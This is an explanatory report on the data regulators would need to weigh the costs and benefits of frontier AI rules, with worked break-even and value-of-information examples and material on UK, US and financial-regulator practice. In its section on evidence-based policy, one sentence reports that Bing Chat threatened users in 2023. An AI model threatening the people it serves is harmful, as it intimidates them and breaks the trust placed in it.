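# The Data Regulators Would Need for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Frontier AI Rules

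## What a cost-benefit analysis of AI rules involves and who holds the evidence

Cost-benefit analysis estimates the gains and losses from a rule compared with not having it, in money where possible. Governments use it to choose between versions of a rule and defend their choice. US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson, a Harvard researcher on the method, and they have decades of practice on subjects such as air pollution. Frontier AI is harder to analyze. Most of the facts an analyst would need are held by frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten of these companies in the United States.

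### Costs, benefits and the baseline

Every figure in the analysis is a difference between two futures, one with the rule and one without it. Analysts call the future without the rule the baseline, and it usually includes some of what the rule would require. If a rule made developers wait thirty days before releasing a model while the government tested it, a developer that would have spent twenty of those days on its own tests anyway would lose only ten. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a presidential order that, since June 2026, has also asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to thirty days of early access. For a company that already complies in full with that request, making it compulsory would add almost no cost and almost no benefit, because both are measured against the same baseline.

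State laws belong in the baseline too. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists a California act that has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, a New York act that takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois requirement for yearly audits from 2028. A federal rule that required the same documents would add little to either costs or benefits.

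In a cost-benefit analysis of an AI rule, any benefits of AI that the rule takes away count as costs. For example, customers can get a better model a month late or never get a feature. Harms from AI that the rule prevents count as benefits. The costs also include the developer's compliance work, government spending, and lost consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who expects AI to be both enormously useful and enormously dangerous will therefore estimate large costs and large benefits.

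Weighing a rule is also different from weighing the technology it governs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July and that Congress has not passed, compares totals for the technology. It defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. With invented figures, a model worth $50 billion a year to its users and carrying $1 billion a year of expected harm would meet that standard. If a $10 million safeguard would remove half the harm, an analysis of a rule requiring it would compare $10 million with $500 million and strongly favour the rule, although the model had already met the bill's standard without the safeguard.

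### The rules that need weighing

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) shows how varied federal proposals had become by November. The FRONTIER Act contains most of the duties whose costs regulators might have to estimate. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). Larger developers would have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, including how they protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and pay for a yearly outside audit. All covered developers would have to publish a report with each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier.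 According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that verifier could see unredacted records at any time, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk.

Other proposals go further in different ways. Senator Mark Warner wants the federal standards institute to lead a process for testing models. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency exists.

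These rules impose different burdens. A reporting duty mostly takes staff time, which a developer can state and an agency can roughly check. Security duties require equipment and probably slow research somewhat. Customers bear the main loss from a release delay or a limit on use, and outsiders can hardly observe that loss.

The baseline may also change while an agency is working. The bill as introduced would have barred states from imposing new duties of the same kind. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's office released an outline in November under which more protective state laws would survive. An analyst could count the state paperwork displaced by the federal rule as a benefit under the original bill, but much of that benefit would disappear under the outline.

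### When a government has to do the analysis

In the United States, an agency first drafts a rule and an analysis to go with it. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which has roughly fifty staff and is part of the White House budget office, reviews both. The agency then publishes the proposal, takes public comments, revises the rule, and sends the final version back to OIRA for review. After that, anyone the rule harms can challenge it in court if they have legal grounds.

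Agencies must do the full analysis for "economically significant" rules. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines these as rules with a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or with a material adverse effect on such things as a sector, jobs, competition or public safety. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in April 2023, but President Trump revoked that change on his first day back in office (Ballotpedia, *Significant rule*). *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) counts 98 reviews of economically significant rules among the 449 reviews OIRA carried out in 2025. A serious frontier AI rule would probably qualify as economically significant. A developer at the $10 billion floor of the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so a rule that raised that one company's spending by 3 percent would roughly reach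 the $100 million threshold.

Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 extended OIRA review to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) applies the review requirement to every stage of a rule, including early notices issued only to gather information. In the summer of 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may remove the heads of such agencies at will, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*, and the ruling leaves the agencies little room to resist.

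All of this rests on presidential orders, so a president can change it quickly. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of some air-pollution rules. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that the agency's legal task stayed the same, because the Clean Air Act directs it to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits. Much therefore depends on what Congress writes for AI. The FRONTIER Act would require ordinary notice and comment and give the Commerce Department 180 days to issue the first regulations. That is too little time to design, collect and clean a new dataset and still leave room for public comment.

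In the European Union, the Commission prepares an impact assessment before proposing a law with significant economic, social or environmental effects, and an internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board reviews the assessment. UK departments also write impact assessments, and an independent Regulatory Policy Committee examines the larger ones. The Commission's 2021 assessment for the AI Act predates the Act's duties on general-purpose models, which the member states and the European Parliament added during negotiations.

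A government can also restrict AI without making a rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Such actions carry no duty to analyse costs and benefits. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent and less stable than ordinary rulemaking.

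### Whether a weak analysis can sink a rule

Better data would matter less if poor analysis did no damage to a rule. A 2024 study of the United States, based on the legal literature and conversations with administrative lawyers, concluded that cost-benefit requirements were unlikely to stop frontier AI rules. It cautioned that many of its judgements rested on only a few readings or conversations.

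The study examined the actors who could block a rule. Inside agencies, analysis often comes after the decision. In a sample of 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018, only 37 put numbers on at least some costs and some benefits. Agencies withdrew about 6 percent of rules during OIRA review, and OIRA formally returned fewer than 1 percent. When a president wanted a rule, political considerations usually outweighed economic ones. OIRA did adjust the strictness of rules based on the numbers, but mainly for narrow, technical rules with good analyses, which the author guessed were under 15 percent of the total.

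Courts overturned roughly 30 percent of the rules that litigants challenged, mostly for reasons other than the substance of the economic analysis. Courts usually test whether the agency acted in an "arbitrary and capricious" way, and an agency can generally pass by giving a reason for each choice. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld a data-collection rule from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which had described the value of preventing financial crises without estimating it. The court held that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable." Cass Sunstein, a former head of OIRA, thinks even a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive without a figure for its benefits. He would still prefer a break-even analysis, which calculates how much harm a rule must prevent to cover its cost. If a crisis would cost $60 billion, a rule costing $600 million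 a year would break even by cutting the yearly chance of a crisis by one percentage point.

In 2011, however, the same appeals court threw out a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on shareholders' nominations of company directors because it found the economic analysis inadequate. A statute required the commission to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation, which gave the challengers grounds to contest the analysis. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks might give an AI company similar grounds.

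Some critics doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits AI rules. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who argues that there is "an overwhelming case against" regulating AI for existential risk now because rules would obstruct extraordinary benefits. It also notes that where catastrophe is possible, Sunstein asks regulators only to pick the cheapest way to reach their goal, not to do a full cost-benefit analysis. Outside AI, The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* (2026) presents Greg Leiserson's proposal to stop requiring cost-benefit analysis for tax and benefit rules. He argues that the requirement slows and distorts work on those rules.

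The study's account of the White House is its most outdated part. The study was written under an administration friendly to regulation, and noted that a second Trump term might bring a cap on regulatory costs. That cap came within days, in Executive Order 14192, which tells agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for each new one and to add no net cost. The Week's *The 7 biggest deregulation actions Trump has taken* reports that the Economic Policy Institute calls this "effectively impossible." Under the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025), significant final rules count if they impose any cost above zero. The tally includes only costs, so a rule gets no credit for preventing harm.

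That gives the cost estimate more influence than the 2024 study assumed, and for an AI rule the developers are best placed to supply it. An agency without its own records could not easily check their figure. But the cap may constrain agencies less than its wording suggests. It exempts rules on national-security functions, and some frontier AI rules might qualify. Officials also told government auditors that eight of nine sampled deregulatory actions under the milder two-for-one order of Trump's first term would probably have happened without it.

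### Who holds which records

An agency that wanted its own figures would need three kinds of records. Usage records show who uses a model, how much, for what tasks and at what price. Compute records show how much computing power a company uses, and for which training, research or customer workloads. Deployment records show which model version was available to whom, when and with which safeguards, and what went wrong.

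No single party has all of it.

| Holder | Usage | Compute | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Activity and payments of its direct customers | The split between training, research and serving customers | Versions, release dates, safeguards, internal incident logs |
| Cloud provider | Billing for models sold through its own platform | Chips and hours rented to each developer, usually without the purpose | Which models it hosts, and where |
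| Reseller or app maker | The end users behind what the developer sees as one large account | Little | Which product runs on which model, and the complaints |
| Business customer | What staff did with the output and what it was worth | Its own rented or purchased machines | Failures and losses inside the firm |
| Government | Its own purchases, plus surveys and tax data | Fragments, such as export-licence files | Incident reports and results of its own tests |

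Some companies appear in two rows. Google, for example, is both a developer and a cloud provider. Nobody has a complete usage record for models whose weights anyone can download, because people run copies on their own machines.

Little of this evidence is public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommends policies that generate evidence as well as use it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that a governance system should encourage sharing information on model usage with government and the public, for economic and labour-market analysis. Companies do publish some figures. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites measurements that Anthropic released in September 2026 and the registration statement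 that the company filed with the securities regulator in October. Such filings mostly give company-wide totals.

Analysts can't work out the cost of a rule from totals and averages alone. Suppose a developer with 1,000 business accounts adds a safeguard that refuses some biology questions, then reports that average monthly spending per account fell from $100 to $90. The average would fall by that amount if every customer cut spending by a tenth, if a hundred laboratories stopped spending while everyone else carried on as before, or if existing customers changed nothing and 250 new accounts spent $50 each. The cost of the safeguard could therefore range from nothing to the loss of an essential tool for a hundred laboratories.

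An account-level record, with one row per customer account and period, separates these cases if it is a panel, which follows the same accounts over time. The same detail can expose a customer's identity or a company's prices, so a regulator has to justify asking for it. The export-control order of June 2026 is an example of where such a file could help. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. Rows covering the weeks before, during and after the shutdown would show which customers moved to a rival, which waited, and which never came back. Losing a model already in use differs from waiting for a new one, but few other events would allow as direct a measurement of what a release delay costs.

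## Turning a proposed rule into a list of numbers to find

A regulator has to know which numbers its decision depends on before it demands account-level records. Governments have already produced estimates for several AI rules without any company records, and the numbers their analysts had to guess are a good guide to what is worth collecting.

### Official estimates made without company records

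The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compared three ways of regulating AI with doing nothing. The lightest option would have existing regulators follow voluntary principles. The middle option would give them a legal duty to consider those principles and a central team to help them. The heaviest would create a new AI regulator to enforce requirements modelled on the EU's draft AI Act. The department estimated net costs over ten years of £168 million, £351 million and £7.5 billion respectively.

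Compliance makes up £6.7 billion of the last figure. The department calculated this by multiplying the number of firms by the share that would have to act, the number of AI systems per firm, the share of firms in each risk category, and a cost per system. That cost was £36,981 for a high-risk system and £3,305 for a lower-risk one that interacts with people. For 2023 alone, this came to £49 million for the 3,388 firms that sell AI and £513 million for the roughly 573,000 firms in other businesses that use it. The £513 million depends heavily on two shares. The department counted 40 percent of these firms as in scope, because its research suggested that about that many built AI in-house, and it assumed that each would pay half of what an AI seller pays. If they paid a quarter instead, the rule would cost £256 million less a year.

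The evidence on benefits was thinner. The department put a money value on only one benefit, extra sales from greater public trust. For the two lighter options, it assumed after consulting experts that regulation would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It counted 40 percent of that as a change in perceived risk, applied a coefficient of 0.12 from a study of online shopping, and multiplied by AI revenues of £11.2 billion and a profit margin of 10 percent to get £2.7 million a year. It rated avoided harm, a central reason for having a rule, only as low, medium or high. It also left out what customers would lose from higher prices, because the prices and quantities of AI systems vary so much. Its closest evidence on how buyers respond to price covered computer spending between 1955 and 1984.

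On the money figures alone, doing nothing is the best option. The department still preferred the middle option, so its choice depended on effects that it had rated only in words. If avoided harm were the only such effect, the middle option would have to prevent £184 million more of it over ten years than the voluntary one. Better compliance data would not have settled the choice. Even if every firm that only uses AI could comply for free, the heaviest option would still cost about £1.4 billion, far more than the other two.

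Much of the method came from the consultancy Frontier Economics. For its 2023 report, *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance*, it interviewed seven AI firms, held a workshop with seven more, and spoke to one regulator and two experts. To estimate how many firms a ban on certain systems would close, it used risk levels and percentages supplied by the government. Each sector was rated low, medium or high risk, and a medium-risk sector was assumed to lose 5 percent of its AI firms. On these assumptions, a central regulator would shut out about 3.2 percent of AI firms. Frontier Economics halved this to 1.6 percent for existing sector regulators, reasoning that specialists would target bans more accurately. Its model then estimated that bans under the central regulator would destroy twice as much revenue as bans under sector regulators, a result it called assumption-driven.

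The consultants found no usable estimate of how much of a cost increase AI firms pass on to customers, so they assumed half. They also assumed that each £1 of higher prices would reduce market revenue by 50p. An EU study they used put the share of high-risk firms at 10 percent without explaining why. Even simple counts differed between the two British documents, dated a week apart. The consultants assumed 1,506 AI firms in 2020 and a central regulator with 500 staff, while the department started from about 3,200 firms in 2022 and assumed 300 staff.

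The UK government's later *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* avoided such guesses by giving no money figures. It describes the likely costs and benefits of each option in words, on the grounds that the evidence was changing too quickly.

California had to estimate the cost of rules on privacy risk assessments and automated decisions, such as the screening of job or loan applicants by software. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reviews the state's official cost assessment. After talking to people in industry, the state's economists allowed 120 hours per business for a first risk assessment, at $56.40 an hour, the plain average of the wages of a clerk, a compliance officer and a lawyer, for a total of $6,768 per business. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have to do one, so they averaged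 the costs for 25, 50 and 100 percent of them and got $207 million. This amounts to assuming that 58 percent of businesses fall under the rule, a share for which nobody had evidence. For automated decisions, they allowed 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, based on their "own understanding" of what the rule would change, and arrived at $835 million for the first year.

Rinehart objects to the averaging and argues that the top estimate should assume every business has to comply. He also points out that small firms would hire outside help. At the $148 an hour he found for cybersecurity consultants, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760. A count of the businesses that use automated decisions would have removed most of this disagreement.

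One official estimate does concern frontier developers. Under President Biden's executive order on AI, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports from companies with models or computing clusters above set thresholds. The bureau expected zero to fifteen companies to qualify and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each for fifteen companies. It did not convert the hours into dollars. Three trade groups replied that the figure was much too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

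Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, who found one estimate that understated the burden by as much as $270 million and another that overstated it by more than 12 million hours. He asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer facing the Commerce rule, and they estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. He treats these answers only as a rough check, and they can't do much to settle the dispute because they aren't based on logged hours either.

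The sums in this dispute are small, though. At $100 an hour, 5,000 hours cost $500,000, and even fifteen companies paying $815,500 each would spend $12.2 million in total. British and Californian costs reached hundreds of millions because the rules covered tens or hundreds of thousands of firms. A rule on frontier AI would cover a handful of developers with a very large number of customers, so its cost would depend mainly on the customers' losses, which the British department left out.

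### The net-benefit equation

A regulator can put everything it needs to know about a rule into one line:

*Net benefit = avoided harm − compliance cost − value lost through delay or restriction − the regulator's own cost*

Each term then breaks down into quantities that someone could look up, measure or at least argue about. For a rare disaster, avoided harm is the reduction in its probability multiplied by its cost. For everyday harms such as fraud, it is the number of incidents prevented multiplied by the average loss. The value lost through a delay is the number of accounts, times the days they wait, times how much more a day with the new model is worth to each user than a day with whatever they would use instead.

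| Term | Numbers to find | Where they would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided harm | Incidents by model version and safeguard; loss per incident; chance of a disaster with and without the rule | Deployment records for the incidents; expert judgement for disasters that have never happened |
| Compliance cost | Staff hours, equipment, outside auditors, computing power used for required tests | Developers' accounts; compute records |
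| Value lost through delay or restriction | Accounts affected, days lost, tasks given up, what each account used instead | Usage records; release dates from deployment records |
| Regulator's own cost | Staff, premises, data systems | The agency's budget |

The last row is the easiest to fill in. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology used other regulators' accounts to estimate an annual cost of about £106,000 per employee, multiplied that by 300 staff, and added 10 percent because such estimates tend to be optimistic. The result was £34.9 million a year.

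The third row is easy to get wrong because lost sales differ from lost value. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month for a model that is worth $50 a month to her. If she loses it and has nothing else to use, she is $30 a month worse off, and the developer loses $20 minus the cost of serving her. Revenue figures would show only the $20. Frontier Economics used lost revenue as its measure and warned that this misses the loss to customers who keep buying at a higher price. It also left out compliance costs that firms absorb, comparing them to a tax that moves money from one group to another. That comparison is hard to accept for staff time, because a week an engineer spends on paperwork is lost to other work, whoever pays for it.

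An analyst can turn a legal duty into a list by writing down, from the text of the rule, who would have to act differently from the baseline. For example, a thirty-day review before release changes what the developer's testers do, what customers can use that month, and what the agency has to pay for. Each change needs a unit, a period, and a low and a high value. The gap between the low and high values is as useful as the best guess, because it shows which numbers are worth researching further.

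### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a rule delays a new model by thirty days so that the government can test it. If 100 million account holders are waiting for the model, and each loses $2 of value by using the old one for a month, the delay costs them $200 million. Compliance adds $30 million. If we set the regulator's own cost at zero for simplicity, the review costs $230 million in total.

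Nobody knows how much the review would reduce the risk of a disaster, so the analyst does a break-even analysis. If the disaster would cause $10 billion in damage, the review would have to lower the probability by 2.3 percentage points ($230 million divided by $10 billion) to repay its cost.

A review can't reduce a risk by more than the risk itself, so if the chance of this disaster without the rule is only 1 percent, the review can't break even at $10 billion in damage, however well the testers work. An official who supports the rule must believe either that the risk from this release is above 2.3 percent or that the damage would be greater than $10 billion. With damage of $100 billion, the break-even reduction falls to 0.23 percentage points.

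Now suppose the regulator obtains account-level records and finds that the $2 loss is an average across two groups. Ten million heavy users lose $11 each, or $110 million, and the other 90 million lose $1 each, or $90 million. The total is still $200 million, but the regulator can consider giving the heavy users the model at once. That would reduce the cost to $90 million plus $30 million of compliance, and lower the break-even from 2.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

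Some of the danger may come from the exempted accounts, so the exemption could give up some of the risk reduction. It saves $110 million, so it is worth having only if it gives up less than 1.1 points. Say the full review would cut the risk by 3 points, for a net benefit of $70 million. If the heavy users account for a third of that reduction, the exemption leaves 2 points and the net benefit rises to $80 million. If they account for half, it leaves 1.5 points and the net benefit falls to $30 million. Usage records can identify the heavy users but not how dangerous they are. The regulator would also need incident reports that it can match to types of account, and even those may not cover a kind of disaster that has not happened yet.

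The example also leaves out other factors. A developer that releases four such models a year would impose the delay four times. Some customers use AI to prevent harm, such as by finding security flaws, so making them wait may increase the danger. The developer may lose business to a foreign rival during the month. The calculation should also exclude any days of delay already in the baseline.

### Which number to collect first

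A number is worth collecting if learning it could change the decision. Economists define the value of information as the expected result of deciding after learning the number, minus the expected result of deciding now.

For example, if the thirty-day review has no exemption and cuts the risk by 3 points, its expected net benefit is $70 million, so a regulator that had to decide today would go ahead. We can then treat one number at a time as uncertain, with a low and a high value that are equally likely.

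| Uncertain number | Net benefit if low | Net benefit if high | Value of knowing it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost: $15m or $45m | +$85m | +$55m | $0 |
| Loss per account: $1 or $3 | +$170m | −$30m | $15m |
| Cut in risk: 1 point or 5 points | −$130m | +$270m | $65m |

Learning the compliance cost is worth nothing here because the regulator would go ahead at either value, even though the high one is three times the low one. But if the regulator learned that the loss per account was $3, it would drop the rule and avoid a loss of $30 million. There is an even chance of that, so learning the loss per account is worth $15 million, and a survey or data collection that costs less would pay for itself.

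The cut in risk is the most valuable number to know, but also the hardest to get from company records. An agency could spend years on it and learn little. It should therefore decide what to collect first based on the table's last column, the cost of finding each number, and the chance of success. In this example, the loss per account is probably the best place to start, because it can change the decision and a few companies already have the evidence in their databases.

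The British assessment calculates compliance costs at length, breaking them into hours and wages. It offers only a case study of avoided harm, the benefit that could have justified the chosen policy. The case study assumes, without data, that AI caused 1 percent of the £127 billion that workplace discrimination was said to cost the UK, and that regulation would prevent a tenth of that share, for a gain of roughly £100 million.

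### When users switch to models outside the rule

So far the example has assumed that customers who lose access wait. Some will go elsewhere, which changes two terms of the equation. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) describes a formal model of this problem. In the model, users choose between governed channels, which society can monitor, and ungoverned ones, based on relative cost. Export controls, licences and limits on hardware work by changing those costs. Depending on how users respond, a policy can reduce the uncontrolled spread of AI, leave it unchanged, or speed it up.

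The thirty-day review shows how a rule could backfire. Suppose 5 million of the 100 million accounts switch to a model that anyone can download and run without safeguards. Each loses $1 instead of $2, so the rule costs $5 million less and the break-even falls slightly, to 2.25 points. But if the review removes 3 points of risk among the users who stay and the switchers add 1 point, the net reduction is 2 points, which is below the break-even, so the rule's costs exceed its benefits. A regulator that counted only the lower cost would think that switching had improved the rule.

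Who switches matters more than how many do, because a person planning an attack has a stronger reason than most to leave a monitored service. A handful of such people could cancel the benefit from millions who stay. A regulator could see from one company's account-level records that an account was no longer used, but not whether its owner gave up, moved to another regulated developer, or downloaded an unregulated model. Records from several developers could identify some of the moves between regulated services, if the regulator had a lawful way to match accounts. The regulator would have to rely on surveys or download counts to estimate moves to downloaded models.

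The length of the restriction matters too. Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by months, so during a thirty-day delay most customers would probably stay with the developer's older model. A permanent ban on some capability gives the alternatives time to catch up. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, models how this happens. Once a frontier model has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware, algorithms and know-how improve, and more actors find it worth acquiring. An analyst who credits a ban with 3 points of risk reduction every year for ten years is therefore likely to overstate its benefit. The figure should normally shrink from year to year, though the early years may be very valuable if defenders use them to prepare.

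### Releasing a model in stages to learn from it

A regulator may be able to get data by allowing a limited release, instead of acting without data or waiting for it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, work out when a limited release is the best policy. Their model has one developer and two periods. The more people use the AI system, the more harm it may do to everyone, including people who don't use it. The developer is more optimistic about that harm than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic.

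In the first period, the system can go to everyone or to a limited group of testers. A larger test has a better chance of revealing how harmful the system is. The paper gives that chance as (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *μ* is the number of testers, *κ* is the number needed to be certain of finding out, and *α*, which is at most 1, describes how quickly information arrives. If *κ* is one million and *α* is 0.5 (invented values), a test on 10,000 people has a 10 percent chance of success, and one on 250,000 has a 50 percent chance. When *α* is below 1, each additional tester raises the chance by less than the one before.

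Economists' usual remedy for such harm is a tax equal to the damage. Guerreiro and colleagues show that it fails here. An optimistic developer who must pay for damage after it happens expects a small bill and takes too much risk. A tax set in advance can correct the decision on full release, but it may lead the developer to test on too many people. They propose that the regulator either approve the release or order a test and set its size. After a test, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to allow full release or withdraw the system. In their model, this gives the best outcome for society.

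Financial regulators already do something similar. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "sandbox" in 2015, in which firms try new products on a limited group of customers, and more than fifty other financial regulators have since set up their own.

Staged release can also provide data for a cost-benefit analysis, an advantage that the model doesn't cover. If the developer picks the first accounts at random, the accounts still waiting form a comparison group. The difference between the two groups in work finished, money spent or use of rival products is a direct estimate of what a month with the new model is worth. The regulator would then have the loss per account, the number that was worth $15 million in the example above.

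The test would reveal much less about rare disasters. If one million accounts use a model for a month without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million, by a standard rule of thumb. At that rate, 100 million accounts would produce 300 incidents a month. If the danger comes from a single account in 100 million, a random test on one million has a 1 percent chance of including it. Guerreiro and colleagues also count red-teaming, in which hired experts try to make a system misbehave, as a form of testing. It is likely to find more rare dangers than ordinary use would. Their policy also works only if the regulator can undo the first release. The regulator can switch off a service that runs on a developer's computers, but it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

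Staging can also prevent harm directly. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, a bank gets time to use AI to find and repair its weaknesses before an attacker can strike. A longer head start is not always better, because an attacker who expects the repairs will hurry, and the cost of keeping everyone else waiting can favour a shorter one. A regulator weighing a thirty-day delay should therefore ask who gets the model during that time. If banks and hospitals have it, the delay may cost less and prevent more harm than one that shuts everybody out.

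### Whether to regulate before the evidence exists

Some people think that a government that can't fill in the equation shouldn't regulate yet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects and argues against several versions of this view. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2024 bill on the dangers of advanced models, he said that policy had to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants no new kinds of rules until people better understand how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to check the estimate against.

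If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there is no number for the first term of the equation, and there never will be. Break-even analysis only partly solves this problem, because someone still has to judge whether 2.3 points is plausible. If the break-even is 0.001 points or 50 points, most people could agree on the answer without any data. For values in between, reasonable officials can disagree about the same analysis. Critics of cost-benefit analysis in finance also know this problem well.

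Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so waiting for more of it is not neutral. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Subtle or widespread harms are harder to measure than obvious ones. A safety record can also look excellent before a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. They add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies spent decades calling for more research as a way to put off regulation. They conclude that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list fifteen objectives for doing so.

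The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. In one of the articles that Casper and colleagues criticise, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policy. They also call for incident reporting and a registry, without giving regulators a particular role in either. The two sides still disagree about whether companies should have to report before anyone has shown that their models do serious harm. The equation gives some support to requiring reports that early, because a duty to report delays no release and restricts no customer, so the term that dominated the worked example is close to zero. Winter and Bullock (2026) claim more broadly in *Radical Optionality* that some policies would reduce AI risk without meaningfully slowing innovation.

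Reporting has costs, which its supporters sometimes ignore. A report prevents no harm until somebody acts on it, so its benefit is the value of the information, which may be small. In the example, that value was $15 million. The official burden estimate for the Commerce Department's reporting rule works out to perhaps $500,000 a year, which makes collecting the data clearly worthwhile. At the other estimate, $12.2 million, the benefit would barely exceed the cost if the data informed only one decision, though the same records could serve several rules and many releases. The dispute over how many hours reporting takes could hardly affect a rule that costs customers $200 million, but it might decide whether a reporting rule is worth having.

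Some costs of a reporting rule don't appear in an estimate of hours. The people who can explain a developer's test results often also run its safety tests, so reporting takes time away from testing. A central file of customer records would attract thieves. The agency needs staff who can understand what it receives, and the fifty-person central team in the British middle option would have cost £5.8 million a year. A reporting rule can also become an excuse for delay if every proposal has to wait for another year of data.

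An agency can limit these costs by naming the decision that each requested field might change. If it is considering an exemption, for example, it could request monthly spending by account before and after a safeguard takes effect. Companies would have good reason to object to a general request for all information relevant to AI risk, because it isn't tied to a particular decision.

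## How financial regulators use account-level records

Banks and brokers already send regulators the kind of account-level records that an AI regulator would need to request. Regulators in the United States and Britain have used these records to weigh rules on credit card fees, risky trading accounts and small investors' share orders. They could put money values on harms that the British AI assessment only rated in words. Even with this data, a court struck down one of the rules over the wording of a statute, and banks and brokers complained that nobody outside the agencies could check the figures.

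### How the US consumer bureau arrived at an $8 late fee

Since 2009, US law has required credit card late fees to be "reasonable and proportional" to the missed payment. A card issuer can calculate a fee from its own costs or charge a "safe harbor" amount that the regulator presumes to be lawful. In early 2024 that amount was $30 for a first late payment and $41 for another within the next six billing cycles. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Credit Card Penalty Fees (Regulation Z)* (2024), cut it to $8 for issuers with at least a million accounts and dropped the higher amount for repeat lateness. Issuers in the bureau's data had charged $14.5 billion in late fees in 2022.

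Most of the evidence came from the Y-14M, a monthly report that the Federal Reserve has required from the largest bank holding companies since 2012. The Fed uses it for stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession, and shares it with other agencies. The reporting issuers held just under 70 percent of outstanding US consumer credit card balances. The report has totals for each card portfolio (all of a bank's store cards, for example) and a row for each account in each month. The bureau used all the totals and a random 40 percent of the account rows.

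The $8 figure depends on a ratio that the CFPB's *Credit Card Late Fees* (2023) explains. For each portfolio, the bureau compared a month's late fee income with what the bank spent on collecting missed payments. It first had to exclude the cost of collecting debts that the bank had already written off, or "charged off", because the existing rules did not let issuers recover that cost through late fees. The Y-14M has only a single total for collection costs, so the bureau estimated the excluded share using records it had ordered from six major issuers on the commissions they paid to outside debt collectors. These commissions came to 27 percent of collection costs in 2019 and 21 percent in 2020. The bureau settled on 25 percent and kept the other 75 percent of each bank's reported costs.

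A bank charges the late fee at once but makes most of its phone calls to the customer later, so the bureau compared each month's fees with the average monthly collection cost two to six months afterwards. In its example, a portfolio brings in $15 million of late fees in January and has $20 million of collection costs from March to July. The bureau counts three quarters of those costs, which comes to $15 million, or $3 million a month, so the ratio of fees to average monthly costs is five.

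The bureau found that the average ratio had been above five since August 2021. The average late fee was about $31, so a fee of just over $6 would have covered the average cost, and an $8 fee left some margin.

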